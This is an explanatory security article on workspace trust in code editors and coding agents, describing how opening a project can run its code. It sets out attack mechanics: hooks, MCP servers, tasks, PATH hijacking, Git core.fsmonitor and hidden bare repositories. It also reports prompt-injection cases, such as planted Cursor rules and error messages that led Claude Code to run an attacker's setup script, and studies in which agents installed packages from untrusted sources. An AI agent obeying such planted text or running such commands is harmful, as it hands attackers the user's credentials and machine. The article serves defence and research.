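# Workspace trust in editors and coding agents: how opening a project can run its code

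## Opening a project, and the decision to trust it

Workspace trust is a safeguard in code editors and coding agents. Before the tool runs anything that came with an unfamiliar folder of code, the user has to confirm that they trust the folder. These tools read configuration files inside the folder, and some of those files name programs for the tool to start, so opening a stranger's project can run that stranger's code. Microsoft added the safeguard to its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), in 2021. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, in which a language model edits a project and runs commands on the developer's machine, now have their own versions.

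### A take-home exercise

A developer applies for a job, and the recruiter sends a link to a repository containing a small programming exercise. A repository is a folder of source code together with the history of changes to it, which most programmers keep with a program named Git. The recruiter makes an ordinary request, asking the developer to clone the repository, open it in a coding agent, and fix the failing tests. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) starts from this kind of request, and Microsoft (2026) has documented fake recruiters who make it.

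Cloning a repository copies its files and history to the user's disk. The copy includes hidden folders that a file browser may not show, and some of these hold settings for editors and agents. Barring a flaw in Git itself, cloning does not run anything in the copied files.

The developer now starts an agent, such as Claude Code, in the folder. The operating system creates a process (a running program) owned by the developer's account. Claude Code looks for an earlier trust decision about the folder, finds none, and shows the trust dialog. According to Anthropic's documentation, while the dialog is open, Claude Code holds back all hooks (commands it runs automatically at set events) from settings files, including the developer's own.

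When the developer presses Enter, Claude Code saves the acceptance in a file in the developer's home directory and begins to apply the project's settings. If these include a session-start hook, its command runs immediately as a new process. Claude Code also calls Git on its own to gather facts about the repository, and the Datadog Security Labs researchers found that an environment setting in the project could make it run a program from the repository instead. Their program passed the call on to the real Git, so the session continued normally. In Codex, they did not need to replace Git, because a helper program listed in the project's configuration started as soon as the trusted project opened.

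Nobody has typed a request yet. The model has not produced a word, and the developer has approved no command.

Each of these processes runs with the developer's user privileges, so it can do whatever the account can. File permissions on an ordinary desktop system mostly separate one user from another and do much less to separate one user's programs from each other. On Linux, for example, Claude Code keeps its keys and tokens in a file that, according to Anthropic, has mode 0600, which means only the owner's account may read it. Other users on the machine can't read the file, but a hook can because it runs as the owner.

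A developer's account tends to have broad access. According to Microsoft, the fake recruiters collected API tokens (strings that let a program use an online service in someone's name), cloud credentials, signing keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the contents of password managers. The same machines gave access to source code, the systems that build and release software, and production servers. The developer's other projects are usually a few folders away, and a change slipped into one of them can reach everyone who uses that software.

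### Agents, MCP servers and hooks

A coding agent is an ordinary program wrapped around a language model. The model writes text, including requests to edit a file or run a command, and the program carries out those requests. The program also does some things without the model, such as reading settings files, enforcing permission rules and starting helpers. Most of what project trust controls happens in these steps, which is why the code in the take-home exercise could run without anyone having to trick the model.

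An MCP server is a helper program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for using outside tools. Some servers run on the internet. Anthropic describes a local server as a program that Claude Code starts as a subprocess on the user's machine, and the company's example lets the model control a web browser. For security purposes, a local MCP server is a command line in a configuration file.

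Hooks serve a different need, which is to make an action run every time, whether or not the model would have run it on its own. Anthropic's guide gives everyday examples, such as reformatting every file after the agent edits it, or sending a desktop notification when the agent is waiting for an answer.

Both can be project-scoped settings, which the tool reads from a file inside the project, so whoever wrote the project controls them. This is useful because a team wants the same tools and checks on every machine. Anthropic recommends committing the shared settings file (saving it into the repository's history) for this reason. Everyone who clones the repository, including the job applicant, then gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins.

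### Six parts of a trust decision

A trust decision has six parts: who decides, what they trust, which rights they grant, what the tool shows them, how long the grant lasts, and what happens if nobody answers. Tools with very similar dialogs can differ on most of these.

The user usually decides whether to trust a project. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) gives the VS Code team's reason: the editor "can't tell if the code is malicious or not", whereas the user knows whether it came from an employer, a friend or a stranger. Gemini CLI, however, first checks whether a connected editor trusts the folder, and uses its own list only when no editor is connected, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. A user's earlier choice in the editor may therefore determine whether the agent trusts the folder.

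VS Code prompts users to decide whether they trust the code's authors, but it records that trust for a folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that the grant extends to all subfolders, and that a user can trust a parent folder and everything under it, including repositories cloned there later. Claude Code ties trust to the root of the Git repository and excludes any other repository nested inside. Both tools use path trust, which applies to a location even if its contents change. Content trust applies to particular file contents and lapses when they change. Codex uses a limited form of content trust for project hooks. The user has to review a hook's exact definition before it can run, and again if the definition changes, though Datadog Security Labs point out that this does not cover the contents of a script that the hook calls.

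Trusting a project grants different rights in each tool. In VS Code, it turns on the project's tasks, debugging, the terminal, AI agents and a set of riskier settings and extensions. Without trust, the editor stays in restricted mode, where the user can read and edit the project but the editor tries not to run its code. In Claude Code, trust activates the project's hooks and its allow rules, which let the agent take certain actions without asking. According to Anthropic, rules that only restrict the agent apply from the start because they grant nothing. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex also loads a project's hooks only once the user trusts the project, but it runs the user's own hooks either way. In all three tools, a program that the project starts has the full permissions of the user's account unless something else confines it.

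Before the user answers, Claude Code's trust dialog lists the allow rules and extra directories that the project's settings would grant. The security company Adversa AI criticised version 2.1 for replacing an explicit warning about MCP servers with a generic safety check that did not mention them.

Trust normally lasts until the user revokes it, although in Claude Code, trust for a session that starts in the home directory itself ends with that session. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how approving a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI also approves later changes to it. A developer who accepted the dialog in January and fetches a colleague's update in June may not be asked again.

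Tools differ in what they do when the user doesn't answer the trust prompt. VS Code now opens a new folder in restricted mode with a banner across the top, so ignoring the banner has the same effect as declining to trust the folder. Claude Code waits for an answer in an interactive session, but in a headless run, with no person at the screen, it shows no dialog and treats the folder as trusted. Anthropic warns that a repository's hooks then run even if the user has never trusted the folder.

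### Trusting a project and approving a command

The trust dialog differs from the permission prompts familiar to users of coding agents, though the two are easy to confuse. In Claude Code's Manual mode, if the model proposes running the project's tests, the tool shows the exact command, and the user can allow it once, allow commands like it from then on, or refuse. The user is judging a single action, just before it happens, as part of a task they set. The decision to trust a project comes before any task, and it can start programs whose command lines the user never sees. Permission prompts apply to actions the model proposes, so none appears for a hook, which does not come from the model.

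If the project's settings contain allow rules, accepting the trust dialog also puts them into force, and the agent stops asking about the actions they cover. A developer who clicks through the dialog, planning to check each command later, may therefore never be asked about some of them. Claude Code already asks less often because Anthropic now starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. In that mode, the trust dialog is one of the few questions the developer still answers.

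Approving a command is still not safe. A command that runs the project's tests runs whatever code is in them, with the same privileges a hook would have.

Unlike a malware scan, the trust dialog does not check files for signs of harm, so the decision depends on what the user knows about the source. A scan might not have helped much in the attacks Microsoft describes, because the folder needed to contain little more than an instruction to download something. The project's task fetched the backdoor from the internet after the developer had granted trust. Datadog Security Labs offer a text search for suspicious settings but warn that an empty result does not prove a repository safe.

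A valid digital signature on a change shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly those contents. This helps identify the author but doesn't show whether the author means well, since a fake recruiter can sign the exercise with a valid key. The attackers also stole signing keys, so someone else may have made a signature that appears to be a colleague's.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on which files and network addresses a program can reach, no matter who wrote the program. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex's sandbox governs what the model's commands can technically do, which is separate from whether the project's own helpers start.

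### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the victim does. Here the attacker controls files in the project, and the victim only opens the project.

An attacker can gain control of a project's files in several ways. They may own the whole repository, like the fake recruiter. They may get a single file into someone else's repository through a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers review and then merge or reject. A reviewer who opens the proposed version on their own machine is exposed before anyone merges it. The file may also arrive with a dependency, a package of other people's code that the project uses. Datadog Security Labs cite three malicious packages that installed session-start hooks for Claude Code, which ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project.

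The attacker has no account on the victim's machine and cannot edit the victim's personal settings. The victim clones the project, opens it and at most answers the trust dialog, but does not build it, install its dependencies or run its tests. Malicious editor extensions are outside the threat model because the user installs them separately. Microsoft says Workspace Trust cannot stop a malicious extension from ignoring restricted mode.

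Some people open a project to find out whether they want to run it, such as a reviewer reading a stranger's pull request or a cautious job applicant. Unless opening is safer than running, they have no safe way to look at the project with their normal tools. The distinction matters less to developers who already plan to contribute because, as Dias observed, contributing means running the project's code sooner or later, whether by installing packages, compiling or testing. If they were going to run the tests in five minutes, a hook that runs first does little extra harm, and the trust dialog mostly changes when they take the risk.

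If the attacker's code runs before the user has answered the trust dialog (pre-trust execution), the safeguard has failed to do what it was designed to do. If the code runs after the user accepts, the tool has usually worked as its makers intended, and the dispute is over whether the user could have known what they were accepting.

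## Project files that can start programs

The hook and the MCP server in the take-home exercise are both examples of executable configuration, which is a file that a tool reads in its normal work and whose contents determine which program runs. Most settings don't start programs. Setting the tab width to four spaces, for example, only changes how the editor displays text. But *Cuckoo Attack* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI-assisted editors, points out that many configuration files contain much more than fixed values like this, and that tools often run the commands in them in the background without clear output.

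Whether a project setting is a risk depends on what the tool does with it. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide*, for developers of VS Code extensions, gives two examples. If an extension passes a setting as an option to a command-line program, a hostile project could exploit that option. If an extension reads the user's preferred shell only to choose which help text to display, the setting is harmless, even though its value is the name of a program.

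Some settings can do damage without starting a program. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's settings send the agent's traffic, including the user's authentication token, to a server an attacker chose. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. A trust dialog ought to cover such settings even though they are not executable configuration.

### How a file leads to a program

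A worm called Miasma, which spread between repositories with stolen access tokens, used several kinds of file at once. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that the same commit landed in five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds on June 3, 2026. The commit message described a routine dependency update. One of the six files it touched was a program that stole credentials, and the other five were there to launch it, each through a different tool. Pillar Security's *Your Agents Answer to Hades* credits the maintainer, Florescu, with decrypting and documenting the attack from his own compromised repository.

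The most direct launchers contain the command to run. VS Code reads tasks from a file in the project, usually for jobs such as compiling, and a task can be set to run when the folder opens. Miasma's commit contained such a task. VS Code's *Integrate with External Tools via Tasks* says these automatic tasks never run in an untrusted folder. In a trusted folder, the editor asks once whether to allow them, and by default runs none until the user agrees. After that, running a task normally brings a terminal panel to the front, but the task's author can keep the panel hidden and leave the command out of the output.

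Project files that define hooks and local MCP servers also specify the commands to run. Miasma planted session-start hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Review steps vary even within one tool. In an interactive session, Claude Code lists a project's MCP server as pending until the user approves it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but it has no separate review step for hooks in a trusted project.

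SafeDep writes that opening an infected copy runs the payload "with no further interaction", but this is true at most for people who had already trusted the folder. Newcomers would still see the trust dialog in VS Code or Claude Code. Regular contributors are a large group, though, and the files stayed up for a while. SafeDep's follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, reports that a scan on June 11 still found the payload in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts.

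A setting can also give a program's location, and the tool builds the command that runs it. VS Code's Python extension, for instance, has had a setting for the location of autopep8, which formats Python code. Microsoft's documentation shows a task that, when the user runs it, starts whatever program is at that location. If another program is there and also formats the code, the user sees the expected result and has no reason to look further. Git has similar settings for a credential helper, which supplies passwords, and for a file monitor, which reports changed files.

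Other tools load code from the project into their own process. JavaScript projects commonly keep their own copy of a linter (a program that checks source code for mistakes), such as ESLint, in a modules folder inside the project. An editor extension that uses the project's copy runs whatever code is in it. Microsoft's extension guide warns that a malicious project could include a compromised module. It adds that some configuration files are written in JavaScript, which a tool generally has to run to read. Opening a source file can be enough to run the project's code, because many linters start checking when a file is opened. The user sees the usual underlined mistakes but no command line.

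Environment variables can start a project's code indirectly. They are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts, and one of them, PATH, lists the folders to search for a command. A project that can set PATH can put its own folder first and supply a program with the same name as a common command. The project's program then runs the next time any program in the session calls that command, and the user may not see anything. Datadog Security Labs replaced Git this way in the take-home exercise. Other variables take effect only when a particular program starts, such as the Bash shell or the Python interpreter.

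Files for building, testing and installing do nothing until someone gives the matching command. Miasma's commit added a test script to the file that describes a JavaScript package, so running the project's tests ran the payload. The user sees the ordinary test command but not the script it runs. Strictly, this is outside the threat model, but the boundary is less clear with agents, since an agent can hardly fix the job applicant's failing tests without running them.

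### Files that have to persuade a model

Unlike Miasma's other four launchers, the one for Cursor, an AI-assisted editor, depended on the model choosing to run the command. Cursor lets a project supply rules, which are text that the editor gives to the model. The planted rule contained an instruction to run the payload and a false claim that the project needed it for setup. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model by planting text in material it reads.

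Many agents load AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions, at the start of every session. This automatic loading resembles a hook, but the agent only adds the file's text to what the model reads. Whether a program runs, and which one, still depends on the model.

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured how much depends on it. They planted an instruction to run a harmless script in 100 open-source repositories, then asked an agent to summarise each codebase. They split the attack's success rate into two factors:

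success rate = R × C

R is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file containing the instruction, and C is the share of those sessions in which it then runs the script. When the instruction was at the top of the README, R was 92% and C was 48% in the repositories with the simplest structure, so the success rate was 44%. In the most modular repositories, the success rate was 26.5%, mostly because C was lower. For AGENTS.md, R is 100% by construction, so the success rate equals C.

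In a trusted project, the agent program runs a hook's command without the model deciding whether to run it. A policy written in a text file therefore wouldn't stop the hook, although it can affect which commands the model runs. In one experiment, an AGENTS.md file with a policy against running scripts from the repository cut the attack success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. These percentages may not carry over to other agents, since the experiment used a single open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in a permissive set-up.

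The same type of file can contain both executable configuration and persuasion. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of job, mostly text for the model. Datadog Security Labs showed in earlier work that a repository's skill could also contain commands that ran before the model saw the finished text. Those commands are executable configuration, and the instructions around them are persuasion. The two can also work together. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) lists a flaw in Cursor 1.7 and earlier in which a project's rule files, combined with permissive settings, could lead to commands running on the user's machine.

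### Setup instructions and the packages they name

A README that tells the agent to install a package is a harder case, because installing a package can run its code. The README has an effect only if the model follows it. The dependency list beside it, however, is install-time executable configuration. The model decides only whether to start the installer, which then fetches whatever packages the list names, from whatever sources it specifies, without checking whether either is trustworthy.

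In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (July 2026), Bagmar and Saraf tested how well agents make that decision. They built twelve small Python projects with working code and a trap in the setup material, such as a misspelled package name, an untrusted package index (the server from which an installer downloads) or a version with a known vulnerability. They tested the projects on nine combinations of agent program and model, drawn from four agent programs and seven models. They asked every agent to read the project's files, install all dependencies and check that the main module loads. The request did not mention security.

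Most scenarios ran ten times per pairing. Those based on a single wrong name, and the one with vulnerable versions, used ten packages three times each. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing, because the package's code may already have run by the time of a later warning. For six of the nine pairings, the table gives the number of runs in which the agent caught the attack.

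| Trap | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI | GPT-5.5, Codex | Cursor, automatic model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Missing hyphen in a real name | 30/30 | 30/30 | 19/30 | 25/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
| Untrusted index on the same machine | 10/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
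| Untrusted index on the internet | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Extra index hidden in the dependency list | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Agents were good at spotting suspicious package names but poor at spotting untrusted package sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this comes from the training data, where many security warnings mention misspelled packages, while the option to add another index is a routine part of company setups. No pairing refused a vulnerable version, including the three not in the table. Opus 4.8 often named the vulnerability, but only after it had installed the package. A late warning still has some value in this case because, unlike the other traps, a vulnerable version doesn't run anything hostile at installation.

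The same model behaved differently depending on the agent program. In a longer test on identical files, Opus 4.8 caught the local index in 9 of 30 runs under Copilot CLI and 10 of 10 under Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6, however, caught the internet index more often under Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for approval before a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the two programs differ in several ways, and the experiment does not isolate which differences caused the results.

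Extra instructions helped models detect the problems they mentioned. Prompts about package sources raised detection of the hidden index from 0% to 93% across three models in Codex but did not improve detection of vulnerable versions. A prompt about versions raised Sonnet 4.6's result on one package from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a fixed check of names, sources and versions that runs before each install. It caught ten of the eleven scenarios they tested, but they had built it with those scenarios in mind. The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether developers would have done better.

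### A repository with no malicious code in it

In one of the study's traps, the project's code raised an error recommending a package that appeared nowhere in the project's documentation. All nine pairings declined to install it in every run. The previous month, however, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) had published a demonstration that relied on an error message, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems.

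Claude Code was asked to get a freshly cloned project running. It installed the dependencies, tried to use the software and hit an error with an instruction to run a setup command first, so it ran the command. The setup script fetched a value from the internet and executed it, which gave the attacker control of a shell under the developer's account. The payload was never in the repository, so the attacker could change it at any time without a commit.

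The two results are compatible. In the study, agents treated the error as suspicious because it recommended a package that the project's documentation did not list. In Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, the error repeated a step from the setup notes, and the command was part of the project. The evidence also differs, because Hall and Engelbrecht describe a successful attack but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often Claude Code would have refused to run the command.

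0DIN's researchers argue that no scanner or human reviewer would find the payload. That is true of the payload itself, but the script that downloads a value and executes it is in the repository, and a reviewer who knows what to look for could object to it. The demonstration depended on persuading the model to run that script, whereas in the fake-recruiter attacks an editor task started the download without involving a model. A more capable model might have stopped the 0DIN attack, but it would have made no difference to the editor task.

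### How common risky declarations are

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked at what public projects actually contain. In September 2026 they scanned the agent configuration in 3,171 GitHub repositories. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were what they call setups, with at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills and MCP servers. In 409 setups (15.4%) they found at least one of three things:

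- an MCP server declared as a package with no version number (260 setups)
- a permission rule that lets the agent run a broad class of commands without asking, such as any Python program (67)
- a skill that comes with broad advance approval for tools (101)

Of the 1,063 setups with an MCP configuration, 24.5% had an unpinned package, meaning one with no fixed version.

If a project file names a package without pinning its version, the installer gets whichever version is current in the package registry when it runs. A developer can review the configuration, find it harmless, and get different code from the same line a month later. Pinning reduces this risk if the tool enforces the pin. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) reported a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a repository swap a pinned plugin for malicious code.

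The 15.4% is the share of projects in the sample whose files contained at least one of three declarations, not the share that were malicious or vulnerable. Kapner and colleagues did not run any of the declarations or measure whether users had trusted the projects, whether a sandbox confined the programs, or whether an attacker could have reached any of the packages. A team may also want a broad permission. The figure does not describe GitHub as a whole, because the search favoured repositories that advertise their agent tooling and dropped those with only an instruction file. It also doesn't cover all executable configuration. For example, a hook that launches a credential stealer would not have counted unless the project also had one of the three declarations.

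### Why a list of dangerous file names stays incomplete

A list of files to check before opening a project can help reviewers spot signs of danger, but it cannot show that the project is safe. SafeDep, for example, advises reviewers to treat unexpected changes in the hidden folders for editors and agents as a warning sign.

Attackers can move to a file that is not on the list yet. Earlier Miasma samples planted files for Claude Code and VS Code, and the June version added files for Gemini CLI and Cursor. On the same day, another branch of the worm attacked people who installed packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. Many npm scanners look for install scripts in the file that describes the package. The attackers instead put their trigger in a file that describes how to compile native code. npm processes that file by default if the package has no install script of its own.

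A file on the list may also contain nothing suspicious itself, because it can refer to any other file, such as a script with an innocent name. Listing environment variables works no better. Datadog Security Labs points out that any program can treat a variable's value as something to execute, so a denylist of familiar names "will always be incomplete".

Different tools can interpret the same text differently. Kapner and colleagues withdrew 62 findings about permission rules for "find", a file-search utility that can also launch other programs. They had counted these rules as permission to run anything, but Claude Code's rules exclude the forms of the command that launch programs. Their second, separately written checker had made the same mistake. They also acknowledge that their rules omit some build tools that execute code.

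The list of files that can start programs also depends on which editor extensions the user has installed, since each extension reads its own files. Microsoft calls the questions in its extension guide "not an exhaustive list". Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) reports that when a researcher proposed a specific warning for projects that contain a tasks file, a member of the VS Code team cautioned against treating tasks as the only risk in a trusted folder. VS Code disables an extension in restricted mode if its author has declared nothing about trust, so the omission leaves the user without a feature instead of letting untrusted code run.

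## How earlier developer tools ran project code, and how they were fixed

Long before coding agents existed, text editors followed instructions in the files they opened. Vim, Emacs, direnv, Visual Studio and Git each had a convenient feature that let someone else's files start a program, and their maintainers restricted these features in different ways.

### Vim modelines

Vim is a text editor that runs in a terminal. A modeline is a line of text near the top or bottom of a file that sets Vim's options for that file, such as the width of a tab. Modelines let people with different personal settings edit the same file without spoiling its layout. Vim reads them while opening the file, so the options take effect without any further action from the user.

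A modeline can set options but can't contain arbitrary commands. However, some options take an expression in Vim's scripting language, which Vim evaluates to work out, for example, how far to indent a line. Vim evaluates a modeline's expressions in a mode it calls a sandbox, which blocks shell commands and writing to files. The sandbox is enforced by checks in Vim's own code rather than by the operating system, so every dangerous command needs a check.

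In 2019, Armin Razmjou found a Vim command that lacked a sandbox check (CVE-2019-12735). The command reads a file and treats its contents as if the user had typed them. An expression in a modeline could call it, and Vim then ran the file's contents as commands outside the sandbox. Opening a text file could therefore run a shell command with the user's rights. The flaw affected Vim before version 8.1.1365 and Neovim, an offshoot of Vim, before 0.3.6.

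Vim's maintainers responded with two patches. One added the missing check, and the other stopped modelines from setting any option that takes an expression unless the user turns on a separate setting. The second patch probably did more for security because it still helps if another command turns out to lack a check. It also caused users little inconvenience, since most modelines only set things like tab widths. Debian, a Linux distribution, had already turned modelines off in its version of Vim.

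### Emacs and its list of safe variables

The text editor Emacs lets a file set variables for itself in its first line or in a block near its end. A project can also include a file that sets variables for the whole folder. This is riskier than setting options in Vim, because much of Emacs is written in the programming language Lisp and some variables hold code that Emacs later runs. An "eval" entry contains a Lisp expression for Emacs to run.

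Emacs handles this by checking each value that a file assigns to a variable. A programmer who defines a variable can attach a test for which values are safe. The variable for line width, for example, accepts any whole number as safe. If a value passes its test, Emacs applies it without prompting the user. If a file sets anything else, Emacs lists the variables and prompts the user to decide whether to apply them. The user can also approve a value permanently, but Emacs prompts again if a file gives the same variable a different value. Emacs never saves approval for variables it classes as risky, such as the list of folders from which it loads code.

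Emacs has no user to ask in batch mode, so it treats the answer as no, whereas Claude Code treats it as yes in a headless run.

The list has failed in two ways. Emacs has a stricter setting that applies safe values and ignores the rest without prompting the user. In versions 23.2 to 24.1, Emacs ran "eval" entries automatically under this setting (CVE-2012-3479), even though the default setting prompted the user first. The list of variables also didn't cover code completion. When someone edited Lisp code, generating completion suggestions could run code from the file (CVE-2024-53920). The fix, in Emacs 30.1, relies on a new setting in which users list the files and folders they trust. This is closer to workspace trust than Emacs's older method of judging individual values.

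### direnv and approval of exact contents

direnv is a small program that sets environment variables when the user enters a project's folder in a terminal and removes them when the user leaves. Developers use it because different projects often need different settings. The project supplies them in a file called .envrc, which is a script for the Bash shell. direnv has to run the script to find out what it sets, so a list of safe values wouldn't help.

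direnv uses content trust. When it finds a new .envrc, it blocks the file and shows the user how to allow it. If the user allows it, direnv stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's location and contents. Any later change to the file produces a different hash, so direnv blocks the script until the user approves it again.

Approval covers only the .envrc file. If it loads another file from the project, someone can change that other file without changing the hash. Codex's review of project hooks has the same gap. Users can also tell direnv to allow every .envrc under a certain folder, whatever it contains. That is convenient for people who edit these files often, but it also allows the .envrc in any stranger's project they put there.

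### Visual Studio build events

Visual Studio is Microsoft's older and larger development program, separate from VS Code. Its projects can define build events, which are commands that run before or after it compiles the code. A typical build event copies a finished file to another folder.

In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that attackers it linked to North Korea were using build events against security researchers. The attackers posed as researchers, built a following on social media, and asked their targets to collaborate on studying a vulnerability. They then sent a Visual Studio project that contained exploit code and a malicious library, and a build event ran the library. Sonar, which makes code-analysis tools, later cited the campaign as evidence that developers themselves had become targets.

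This attack is outside the threat model because the victims had to build the project. But building it was a natural part of the collaboration, just as running the tests is in the fake recruiter's exercise. A safeguard when the project was opened would have helped only if it had made the researchers suspicious of the sender.

Visual Studio 2019 asked for confirmation before opening a project that had the Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to files downloaded with most browsers. The security researcher Justin Steven reported in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, published in March 2022, that Visual Studio ran Git on the project even after he clicked Cancel. Some tools for unpacking archives also don't copy the label to the extracted files, so a downloaded project could open without the prompt.

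Visual Studio 2022 replaced this with a trust prompt that did not depend on the label, and declining it prevented Steven's attack. But Microsoft left the prompt off by default, so users with a standard installation didn't see it.

### How Git's core.fsmonitor setting starts a program

Steven's attack on Visual Studio used a Git setting meant to save time. Git keeps an index, a record of the files it tracks and their last known state. To report what has changed, it has to refresh this index, which can mean checking every file. This is slow in a very large repository. The setting, added in version 2.16 in January 2018, lets Git use a separate program that watches the files. Steven gives the example of Dropbox, which used this to speed up work in its main repository.

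The usual sequence is as follows:

1. A person or another program runs a common Git command, such as "git status", which reports changes.
2. Git looks for a repository in the current folder and then in each folder above it.
3. Git reads its settings for the whole machine, for the user, and for the repository. The repository's settings are in .git/config, and they override the other two.
4. If core.fsmonitor contains a command, Git runs it to ask which files may have changed.
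5. Git uses the answer to refresh its index. If the command fails, Git checks all the files itself and continues.

Whoever controls .git/config can therefore choose a program for Git to run. The user may see only the normal output of "git status".

Many other Git settings contain commands, including one for comparing files and another for connecting to a server. Git hooks, which are scripts in the .git folder, run at events such as a commit. But most of these settings and hooks need a particular action from the user, and on Linux and macOS a hook file must also be marked as executable. core.fsmonitor was much more useful to an attacker because, in Steven's tests, it took effect when he checked the status, added a file, committed a change or checked out a file. Thomas Chauchefoin and Paul Gerste of Sonar independently chose the same setting.

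Newer versions of Git include a built-in file monitor, which Git's documentation says users can turn on by setting core.fsmonitor to "true". Most people who want the speed of a file monitor therefore no longer need to name a program in that setting. But Git still accepts a command there, so the built-in monitor did not remove the risk.

### Why a clone is safer than an archive

Each copy of a repository has its own .git folder. When someone clones a repository, Git creates this folder on their machine and writes a new config file in it instead of copying the source repository's. Git also refuses to create project files inside any folder called .git, so an attacker can't include a hostile config file there among the project's files.

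Unlike a clone, a zip file of a project can include the sender's entire .git folder, which unpacking copies to the recipient's disk. Shared drives, synchronised folders and USB sticks can also transfer this folder. A job applicant who downloads a recruiter's exercise as a zip file may therefore get the recruiter's .git/config, whereas cloning the exercise would create a new one.

Bugs have occasionally broken the protection for clones. CVE-2014-9390 let attackers exploit differences in how Windows and macOS treat file names to get files into the .git folder. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-48384* (2025) describes a later bug that let a malicious repository plant a Git hook on Linux and macOS when users also cloned its nested repositories. The Git project treated both as flaws in Git and fixed them, since a cloned repository isn't supposed to control the .git folder.

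### Bare repositories hidden in a clone

Steven also described a way around this protection that didn't depend on a bug in cloning. Git has a second layout, called a bare repository, that servers often use. It has no .git folder and instead keeps its settings and history directly in the main folder.

Git recognises a bare repository by the names HEAD, objects and refs. Git refuses to commit anything named .git, but it accepts these names, so an attacker can commit a bare repository, including its config file, as ordinary files in a subfolder of a normal project. Cloning the project copies these files. Running "git status" at the top of the project is harmless because Git finds the real .git folder there. If the user moves into the subfolder and runs the same command, Git finds the bare repository before it reaches the real one and applies the attacker's settings.

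Steven later learned that another researcher had written in 2019 about using hidden bare repositories with hooks. Combining such repositories with core.fsmonitor made the attack easier to trigger. Many developers set up their terminal to show the state of the current repository beside the cursor, and the terminal runs Git to do this. Entering the folder could therefore be enough, without the user typing a Git command.

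### The fixes in VS Code and JetBrains editors

Editors also call Git on their own to mark changed files and show a project's history. VS Code introduced Workspace Trust in version 1.57 and required extensions to declare whether they could run in an untrusted folder. Its built-in Git extension declared that it could. Sonar recorded the programs VS Code started and found that the editor called Git several times before the trust dialog appeared. The attacker's program therefore ran whether or not the user then trusted the folder.

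Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-34528* (2021) records an earlier Git flaw in Workspace Trust, published in July 2021. In versions before 1.59.0, using Git in an untrusted folder could run code. Steven's attack worked in 1.59.0, so the earlier fix had not blocked every way to run code through Git.

Microsoft assigned CVE-2021-43891 to the flaw that Sonar reported, and in December 2021 it changed restricted mode to disable the whole Git extension in untrusted folders. Steven gives 1.63.1 as the first fixed version, and Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) lists that update as a security release. But *CVE-2021-43891* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists all versions before 1.63.2 as affected.

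The fix also protected people who had cloned a project. Before it, Steven could hide a bare repository in a subfolder and use a VS Code setting in the project to make the editor ignore the real repository at the top. VS Code then searched the subfolders and ran Git on the hidden repository. The victim only had to clone the project and open it. In fixed versions, the user has to trust the folder before this can happen.

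Steven had not reported the VS Code flaw to Microsoft. In July 2021, the company told him that its bug bounty excluded flaws in VS Code extensions, including built-in ones that users couldn't disable. Sonar reported the flaw and received a bounty. If Steven understood the rule correctly, the bounty at first excluded a component that could bypass VS Code's trust dialog.

JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA, PyCharm and other editors, offered a safe mode in some of them for projects whose build scripts could run automatically, but this mode did not cover Git. Steven tested eight JetBrains editors, and his program ran in all of them, even when he chose the safe mode. JetBrains then introduced Trusted Projects, which turns off Git and other version-control features if the user doesn't trust the project.

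The JetBrains flaw is CVE-2022-24345, the number Steven uses, although Sonar calls it CVE-2022-24346. JetBrains's security bulletin for the last quarter of 2021 (JetBrains, 2022) describes CVE-2022-24345 as code running without permission when a user opens a project, and the entry includes the internal ticket number that the company had given Steven. CVE-2022-24346 is a separate flaw involving characters that reverse the direction of text. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* (Nizry) repeats Sonar's incorrect number while reporting that the Git flaw had returned in Claude Code, where Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.71.

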